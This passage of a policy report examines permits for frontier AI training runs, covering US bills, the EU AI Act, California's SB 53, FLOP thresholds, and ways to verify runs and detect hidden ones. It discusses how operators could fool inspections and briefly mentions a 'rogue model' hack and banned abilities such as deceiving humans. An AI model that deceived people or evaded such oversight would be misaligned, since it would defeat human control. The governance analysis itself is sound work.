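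The bill has not become law. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill seems unlikely to pass in its present form before 2029, though parts of it could end up in other legislation.

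### Laws that require notice

Existing laws mostly require developers to tell a government about large models. The 2023 US executive order, while it was in force, required developers to report both current and planned training above 10²⁶ operations. The government could have learned of a run before it began, but the developer did not have to wait for a reply.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets this condition or the provider knows that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the two-week period can begin before training starts.

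Even so, the notice may arrive late. Suppose a developer has 20 clusters like the one in the example, with a combined speed of 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It decides on a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, starts the same day and notifies the Commission two weeks later. By then it has performed

8.1 × 10¹⁸ × 14 × 86,400 ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

almost half the run. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model from the market, but the Act gives it no procedure for approving a run in advance.

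California came closer to regulating the start of training with SB 1047, a 2024 bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down fully, but would not have needed an official's approval for the run. The governor vetoed the bill, and the legislature turned to SB 53, which passed the state senate 37 to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

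SB 53, now law, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. All of them must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have also imposed duties on frontier developers without requiring them to get permission to train.

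A government that wanted to issue permits could still build on these laws, because they create official lists of large developers and establish how to count operations.

### Bills that act at release or after an incident

Other US bills apply once a model exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (*S. 2938*), introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme. The bill's definition of a developer, reproduced on Congress.wiki, includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". But according to Legisletter's summary, deployment triggers the compliance rules, and publishing a model's weights counts as deployment.

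A developer could therefore train such a model and use it inside the company before these rules applied. The same bill calls for proposals on continuous monitoring of chips and cloud services, so its sponsors may have had earlier controls in mind.

A House bill from July 2026 would apply at an even later stage, authorizing the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Its sponsors were responding to a cyber incident that the newspaper described in its headline as a hack by a "rogue model". A shutdown power is useful for a model that runs on known servers, but it does little about stolen or published copies.

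Other drafts rely more on outside checks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, defines safety frameworks, critical incidents and "independent verification organizations". A later law could also have these organizations inspect a developer's plans before a training run.

### How well FLOP works as a trigger

Scher and colleagues limit training by FLOP because a developer can calculate the size of a run in advance. They would rather limit it by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

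The table shows how long a run at each limit would take on the example cluster, and what it would cost if each chip rented for $3 an hour.

| Limit | Where it applies | Time on 1,024 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting under the two treaty drafts | 6.9 hours | $21,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban under the two treaty drafts | 29 days | $2.1 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Sanders and Casar's pause; EU notification | 286 days | $21 million |
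| 10²⁶ FLOP | The 2023 order; S. 2938; California's SB 53 | 7.8 years | $211 million |

The highest limit, 10²⁶ operations, already looks too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If the law had required permits only above this limit, Anthropic could have trained most of those models without one. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute were usually too high, so a regulator relying on them would have overestimated how many models its rule covered.

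Better training methods are the main reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have needed about

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

three years later. A limit meant to catch the same ability would have had to fall below even the 10²⁵ in Sanders and Casar's bill.

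The treaty's limits would also become less effective over time. At the same rate, the ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. A run too small to report would then produce a model that the treaty now bans. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on training methods, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Without such restrictions, an issuer has to keep lowering its limits, which subjects more and more people to them.

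The issuing agency may be able to handle a lower limit. If 200 runs a year each occupied four reviewers for 30 working days, it would need about 110 reviewers. The burden on applicants is a bigger problem. If the limit were 10²² FLOP, a university group renting $21,000 worth of computing would have to hand over its code and wait up to a month. The two drafts reduce this burden by exempting purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, but someone still has to decide who qualifies.

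A change in the limits can also affect a run already underway. Under the agreement, the head of the technical agency can lower the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency. Suppose the ban threshold falls from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP on the fifteenth day of the example run. The run has already passed the new limit, and the agreement doesn't specify whether its written approval still holds. A permit should state whether it remains valid after such a change, since a developer will want to know this before renting 1,024 chips.

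An alternative to limiting the number of operations is to regulate abilities directly. Sanders and Casar's bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. These abilities are closer to what people fear than the number of operations is. But a developer can test for them only once a model exists, so an issuer deciding whether a run may start would have to rely on forecasts or on the developer's previous model.

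Tests of ability would work better in the reviews between tickets. A regulator could use the FLOP limit to decide which runs need a permit, and test results to decide whether those runs continue. The reviews would add cost, and a model could still acquire a dangerous ability between tests or fail to show one it had. The tests would also miss a small run that used an unusually good method, because it would not have needed a permit.

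A third option is to regulate companies, as the charter does. This would cover all of a large developer's runs, whatever their size, and would avoid most disputes over counting. But it would miss a new company with a good method and little money, at least until the company applied for a charter.

### What legal permission adds for each type of operator

A cooperative operator benefits mainly by learning which runs need approval and whom to ask. It can still break the law by mistake unless it also has a gate that blocks unapproved runs.

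The threat of prison deters a covert operator more than a failed software check does, provided the operator expects inspectors to find out. The law can also require other parties to help, for example by making cloud providers refuse to assign machines to customers without a permit. Whistleblowers may matter a good deal, since a large run involves many engineers and some of them will not want to risk 20 years in prison for their employer.

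Domestic law cannot reach a hostile operator in another country. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow countries to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence by other means. Such measures might stop a training run, but they would be acts by one state against another rather than a form of licensing.

### The case for deciding before training

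Supporters of requiring permission before training think that waiting until release to regulate a model is too late. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe if used, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which takes more invasive measures. A model that could automate AI research would be especially hard to contain because it might find more efficient training methods, which would weaken any limit based on FLOP.

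A rule triggered by release would not cover a model that a company uses internally but never releases. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before release. At two bytes per parameter, the example model's weights take up 140 GB, which fits on a portable drive.

Governments could close part of this gap by requiring approval before a developer first uses a model internally, as some proposals for waiting periods would. Such a rule is less disruptive than requiring permission before training because evaluators would have a finished model to test. It would not prevent theft during or just after training, or harm from a model that behaves dangerously while the developer is still testing it. The added benefit of requiring permission before training therefore depends on how likely those two cases are, and there is little evidence on either.

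The bill's sponsors put more weight on the companies' own warnings. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they acknowledge they are losing control. Roll Call quotes Casar as saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Cappelletti quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, including one who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

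Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The majority put it lower, and people who think the chance is tiny will see much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt.

### The case against, and the replies

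Supporters of permits admit that nobody can predict a model's abilities from its code, data and size. Critics can argue that an official reading an application therefore cannot predict them either. Supporters reply that this uncertainty is a reason to set the limits low. That is a fair defence of a cap on size, but it leaves open what reviewers would learn from an application below the cap.

The agreement's list of approved techniques is a partial answer. Inspectors can check whether a run uses only methods that people already understand, which is much easier than judging whether the resulting model will be safe. The review then checks for novelty. Scher and colleagues intend it to slow down the research that produces better methods, and it would.

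Delay is a more practical objection. Twelve 18-day runs in succession take 216 days. If each run depends on the results of the last and approval takes 30 days each time, the series takes 576 days. A team could apply for several versions of the next run at once and use only one, but this would multiply the reviewers' work. Standard approvals for routine runs would help more.

Permits may also favour large companies. If an application costs $200,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, it adds 15% to the $1.3 million cost of renting chips for the example run, but only 0.1% to the cost of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A high limit avoids this by exempting small developers, but Kaplan's figures suggest that it also exempts some of the most capable models. A charter system might be worse for competition, because established companies would have more experience with the department and more money for lobbying.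 Sanders presents the bill as a way to stop "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules, but whether it does will depend on how independent the department is.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It was responding to the announcement of the bill, which the sponsors unveiled three weeks later. Casar, who also expects medical breakthroughs, has since said that the bill would not pause all AI. His answer covers specialized systems better than general ones, because the pause would delay a medical advance that came from a general model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

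A permit system could also give the issuer too much power. A secretary who can redefine advanced AI and inspect any developer's systems could use permits to punish critics or reward friends. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their agreement could help an authoritarian government, but think superintelligence in the hands of a few company leaders would concentrate power far more. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Publishing each permit in a log, as described earlier, would make favouritism easier to spot.

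The most politically powerful objection concerns foreign rivals. Trump has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some Democrats hold a similar view. In an opinion piece his office published before the midterms, Representative Sam Liccardo argued that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century, and that no amount of regulation would stop AI development.

Scher and colleagues largely agree with the critics about a unilateral pause. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that permission has to be international. Casar wants to begin with a mandatory domestic pause, though he acknowledges that some people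 in the industry object to one without an international agreement. The bill would also direct the government to seek such agreements.

A domestic permit system need not require a pause. If approval took a week and most runs passed, the United States would lose far less than six months, and its officials would get practice issuing permits before they had to negotiate over them. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency between countries. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

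## Checking that a run matches its permit, and finding runs without one

An operator can use a valid permit for a run that the permit does not describe, or it can train on machines that have no gate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, since an operator can describe its declared work accurately and still hide other work. Inspectors have to deal with both, because an operator that wants to cheat will choose whichever they are less likely to discover. If inspectors have a 95% chance of discovering a false account of a permitted run and a 40% chance of discovering a secret run, the operator will choose the secret run.

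### Snapshots, transcripts and partial re-runs

Much of the work on checking declared runs builds on a scheme Shavit proposed in 2023. A model's weights depend on its training settings, its data and the order of that data, so it should be very hard to find a different training history that produces the same weights. The scheme relies on this difficulty and has six steps.

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware pauses training and saves a snapshot, a copy of the part of the weights in that chip's memory. It records the snapshot's hash where the operator cannot change it.
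2. The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the data in order, and full checkpoints at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick some of the operator's chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the transcript of the run that the snapshot came from.
5. Inspectors choose a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training in those segments, and compare the results.
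6. If the results match, they test whether the transcript complies with the rules.

Operators will not want to hand over their weights and data, so the last two steps take place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Until then, the inspectors have only hashes of the transcript.

If the example run saves a checkpoint every hour, it has 432 segments. Repeating one segment takes 1,024 chip-hours, or 16 hours on an inspection cluster with 64 chips. Repeating the whole run on that cluster would take 288 days.

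The number of chips to inspect depends on how many the operator owns. Suppose the law requires a permit for runs more than half the size of the example, and an operator with 10,000 chips used 1,024 of them for a run of the example's full size without a permit. Only snapshots from the last nine days prove a violation. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip used in the run has a 59% chance (1 − e^(−0.9)) of holding a snapshot from that period. About 608 of the 10,000 chips will hold such a snapshot, and inspecting 37 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does.

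Catching runs of this size takes many more inspections when there are more chips. Shavit calculates that catching every run of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 13,300 inspections a year for an owner with 100,000 chips. With ten million chips, it would take 1.3 million. Larger runs are much easier to catch because they involve more chips. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough to find runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

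The scheme's least secure part is the transcript. Earlier researchers developed similar re-runs to settle disputes over who owned a model, and others then found ways to fool these checks. Shavit's problem is harder, because the operator knows the true training history and may be willing to spend more on faking one than the original training cost. Shavit suggests requiring the initial weights to come from a short declared seed, and having operators commit to their settings and data before training. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret. Shavit does not prove that these measures make the scheme secure, and leaves that to later research.

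The firmware also has to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator agrees to have monitored.

### Results from newer systems

Shavit's paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built and tested a system with a similar aim, but they intended it to help researchers confirm each other's results, not to enforce regulation.

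Their system adds a record to a signed chain at every weight update. The record contains hashes of the data batch and the optimizer's state, and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. To make a fingerprint, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much smaller one and hashes the result. Any change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to affect many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect by repeating the update. The system repeats about 1% of updates, chosen at random.

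Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. When they added, removed or swapped training sequences, the system detected the change with near certainty at the amounts other research has found sufficient to poison a model. An earlier statistical method could not reliably detect added data. Liu and Sharma also altered a finished model while trying to preserve its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered version they reported.

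In the example run, a 1% check would repeat about 3,750 of the 375,000 updates. An operator that falsified 230 updates, or 0.06% of the run, would have a 90% chance of being caught.

The slowdown is harder to predict. At 19%, it would extend the run from 18 days to 21.4, but the example model is 35 times larger than the largest one tested and uses 512 times as many chips. The low overhead also depends on doing the extra copying while the chips are communicating. Shavit expected operators to accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one, so they may resist 19%.

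The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they have built, but it is a much bigger assumption when the trainer is a company with a billion-dollar model, or a state.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) assign the checking to a committee. They consider a customer that pays an outside provider to post-train a model. The customer publishes the full task in advance, including the initial model, the data and the training procedure. The provider trains the model and commits to its checkpoints before a random draw selects the segments that the committee will repeat.

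Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, so honest re-runs give slightly different results. Su and colleagues measured these differences on ten GPUs and used them to set a limit on how far the gradients may diverge. With fixed training settings, the check wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. It caught every attack they tried, including one tailored to its limit, which each of three earlier methods missed in at least one setting. Checking added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the initial measurements.

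These results cover post-training, which is usually much smaller than pre-training. The method requires most of the committee's members to be honest, and it does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state. The committee also sees the data when it repeats a segment, which is probably the limitation a commercial developer would object to most.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove that objection, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Until recently such proofs seemed hopeless for large training runs, and one estimate put the overhead at 500,000 times. They also dealt with a simplified version of GPU arithmetic. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a blueprint that they think would reduce the overhead to between 2% and 10%.

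Proving only randomly chosen pieces of the computation saves most of the work. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, data and initial weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a separate device hashes the messages between machines. An auditor then picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer recomputes that step and proves that the chosen numbers fit the published hashes. If 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random would miss the error with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰.

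Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They list 13 open problems. The most serious is that nobody has produced such a proof for the backward pass of a model with even a million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the whole method. The blueprint also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their parameters for each token, both of which are common among leading models.

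| Source | Measured | Estimated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Nothing | Number of inspections; that false transcripts are hard to make |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory at 2 billion parameters; detection of altered data and weights | That the trainer cannot alter the recording program |
| Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation for post-training; no successful attacks in the tests | That most committee members are honest |
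| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 1.6% to 8.2% more time to make training exactly repeatable, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips | 2% to 10% total overhead at 405 billion parameters; 36 months to a proof of concept |

### Sampling network traffic in a sealed room

Two rival governments may not trust each other's chips, firmware or recording programs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026, working draft) proposes a system for that situation, using devices attached to the data centre's network cables.

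The devices copy the traffic and hash it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic and keeps a list of which hashes belong to which job. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. These computers check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether the computation complied with the rules. If every check passes, they report little more than that the checks passed.

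The sealed room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and no result leaves until their outputs match. A fibre splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes out, so the operator can confirm that none of its secrets are leaving. The splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

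Cankaya aims to use existing components and keep the system's cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. Engineers have yet to build and test important parts of the system. It is also better suited to checking how a company uses finished models than to checking training, because chips exchange far more data during training. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and relying on audits of them until training checks are ready.

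### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the example run has a record for each of its 375,000 updates, and the operator has falsified 1% of them. With 300 checks, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1%.

The inspectors have looked at fewer than one record in a thousand. The same 300 checks would work about as well on 375 million records, because their chance of finding a false record depends on the share that is false. If only 0.1% were false, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of finding one, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

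A covert operator has to weigh this chance of exposure against what it would gain by cheating. Suppose cheating is worth $100 million to it, and exposure would cost it $1 billion in penalties and lost business. Its expected loss is $950 million at a 95% chance of exposure and $260 million at 26%. If 1% of the records are false, 11 checks are enough to raise the expected loss above the $100 million gain. The risk of exposure does not deter a hostile operator that does not care about being exposed.

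The arithmetic is less favourable when inspectors re-run training after the fact. To repeat an update, they need the weights and optimizer state from just before it. These take up about 920 GB in the example, so storing them for every update would take 345 million GB. Hourly checkpoints would divide the run into 432 segments. If four of those are false, again about 1%, inspectors must re-run roughly half of the segments for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

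Liu and Sharma avoid this by repeating an update while its starting state is still in memory, so their program has to run on the trainer's machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer store the weights from the last 100 updates. In the example, those weights take up only 14,000 GB, but 100 updates last about seven minutes, so an auditor would have to request the weights quickly or rely on an exact replay from an older checkpoint.

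The most blatant violations are easier to catch. If an operator trains a completely different model, every segment is false, and re-running any one of them should expose the violation. Inspectors need large samples mainly to catch small changes, such as a few hours of training on data outside the approved list.

### Can anyone repeat a large run exactly?

Several of these methods depend on repeating a computation and getting the same answer. A reader of the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argued that this is far harder than the draft implies. Every library, every custom program on the chips and the data pipeline would have to behave identically each time, and a routine software update could break this without anyone noticing. The reader expected both honest and dishonest developers to move their work to unmonitored machines to avoid the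 burden.

Cankaya replied that software for running finished models already gives mostly identical results, at least under fixed conditions, and that developers have their own reasons to want this, such as more stable training. In Cankaya's experiments, reproducing a result required knowing little more than the order in which chips add numbers.

The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training, and the available figures partly support both views. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%, which is tolerable, but the figure comes from only eight chips. For one common way of dividing a large model among chips, they report that exactly repeatable settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose new software to avoid this loss but do not report having built it.

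Inspectors could instead accept small differences, as Su and colleagues do, though this causes some false alarms. Suppose honest work fails 0.5% of checks, about the highest rate they found with fixed settings. An audit with 300 checks would then produce 1.5 false alarms on average. If the operator falsified 1% of the records, the average number of alarms would rise to about 4.5, which the operator could plausibly blame on faulty equipment. At a failure rate of 0.055%, the average they found when they varied the settings, an honest audit would usually produce no alarms, and the same cheating would stand out. Lowering the false-alarm rate may therefore deter cheating more than adding checks would.

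The two sides also need to agree beforehand on what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster, and partial penalties. Cankaya wants a similar procedure but leaves its details open, and admits that this part of the draft needs work.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

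None of these checks would detect a second run that the operator never mentioned. Inspectors look for one through compute accounting, in which they multiply the number of known chips by the hours in the period and subtract the chip-hours covered by permits. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

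The example run used a quarter of a cluster with 4,096 chips. Over 30 days, the accounts might look like this.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 4,096 chips for 720 hours | 2,949,000 |
| Example run, under its permit | −442,000 |
| Answering users' questions | −2,200,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | −150,000 |
| Unexplained | 157,000 |

At 40% efficiency, the unexplained hours are enough for a run of about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third the size of the example. The inspectors can probably stop investigating if permits are compulsory only above 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but they have to continue if the limit is 10²² FLOP.

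Permits cover only 15% of the total here, so most of the accounting depends on the operator's other claims. Inspectors can check these claims by re-running a sample of the answers to users, or by classifying jobs from usage data, as cloud providers might. Baker and colleagues would also install power meters and other sensors to estimate independently how hard the chips were working. To use the readings, inspectors need to know how much power a declared job should draw and how efficiently it could have run, both of which Baker and colleagues list as open research problems.

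At a large company, a small error in accounting for compute can be enough to hide a training run. An operator with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours a month, and 1% of that is enough for 1.6 runs the size of the example. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so the example run would fall below their threshold. Compute accounting looks promising for the largest runs, but enforcing a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably require more precise methods.

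### Registries, inspections and informants

The subtraction works only if inspectors know about all the chips. Shavit proposes an international directory that begins at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Monitors would count the chips as they were made and follow them through packaging and shipping. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The directory would list each chip's number and its owner's name, and owners would report sales and breakages.

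Inspectors could check the directory by asking to see particular chips. If an operator had secretly moved 1,024 of its 100,000 registered chips to another site, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The directory is less useful for chips sold before it existed. Shavit noted that hundreds of thousands were already in use in 2023, and that governments might not be able to find many of them.

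Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Low-tech inspections could begin at once. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The political drawback is that governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

Power monitoring and satellite images are most useful for the largest sites. By Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100 chips, a site with 100,000 of them would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, and the example run's 1,024 chips would draw about 1.3 megawatts. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many sites is harder to detect than training in one large data centre.

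Rahman prefers to combine a chip registry with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work. The registry helps because spreading out a run makes it less efficient, so the operator needs more chips in total and has to account for them. Rahman also recommends that registration rules consider a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The right to demand one may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no country has ever used the procedure. Financial investigators could also look for large equipment purchases that do not match the registry.

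Whistleblowers could expose a secret run without any new technology. Suppose 50 people know about the run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. But an operator would choose people it trusted, and they would influence each other, so the chance could be much lower. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes uncertain, though they rate them as nearly ready to use. They rate staff interviews, in which inspectors would look for inconsistent accounts, similarly.

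Laws can make secret runs easier to detect by protecting and rewarding people who report violations. Detection also becomes more likely the longer a run lasts, because more people have a chance to talk and inspectors have more chances to find something. If a government backs the secret run, however, potential informants in that country may have nobody safe to tell. Other countries would then have to rely mainly on their intelligence services.

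### Cheaper checks with a ledger of permits

A permit commits the operator to a description of a run before it starts. Without one, inspectors have to ask the operator what the run was and then test an answer composed afterwards. The permit's hashes cover the code, the settings and the data list, much the same things Shavit wanted operators to commit to before training. The operator cannot tailor these commitments to a later snapshot, because it makes them before it knows what the snapshot will contain.

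The tickets and ledger entries provide the checkpoints' hashes. If an outside party already holds the ledger's latest fingerprint, the operator cannot replace a checkpoint after learning which segment the inspectors have chosen. The inspectors can re-run that segment with the approved settings and compare the result with the recorded hash, or with the stored checkpoint if they allow small differences. Su and colleagues' system also depends on fixing the record before the inspectors choose what to check.

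A zero-knowledge proof could also include the permit's FLOP ceiling. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a running total that starts at zero and increases with every step, and each proof confirms that the total is still below a limit set before training. In the example, the limit would be 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the rest of the method works, this check would require only one more addition and one more comparison per step. Guarantee processors attach receipts to data, and these receipts would serve a similar purpose in hardware.

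Permits help with undeclared runs mainly by making it easier to sort the snapshots that inspectors find on chips. Inspectors can ask which permit a snapshot belongs to and test that one claim. If the operator cannot name a permit, it has to prove that the run was small enough not to need one. That still takes a transcript, because inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of the weights how long training lasted. Operators would therefore need to keep some records of small runs too, though a short re-run might be enough to check those records.

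A permit is less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data as it trains and nobody can list that data beforehand. The permit could still fix the initial model, the tasks, the scoring rules and the FLOP ceiling. The operator would have to add hashes of the new data to the ledger during the run, and inspectors would have to check that the approved procedure produced the data.
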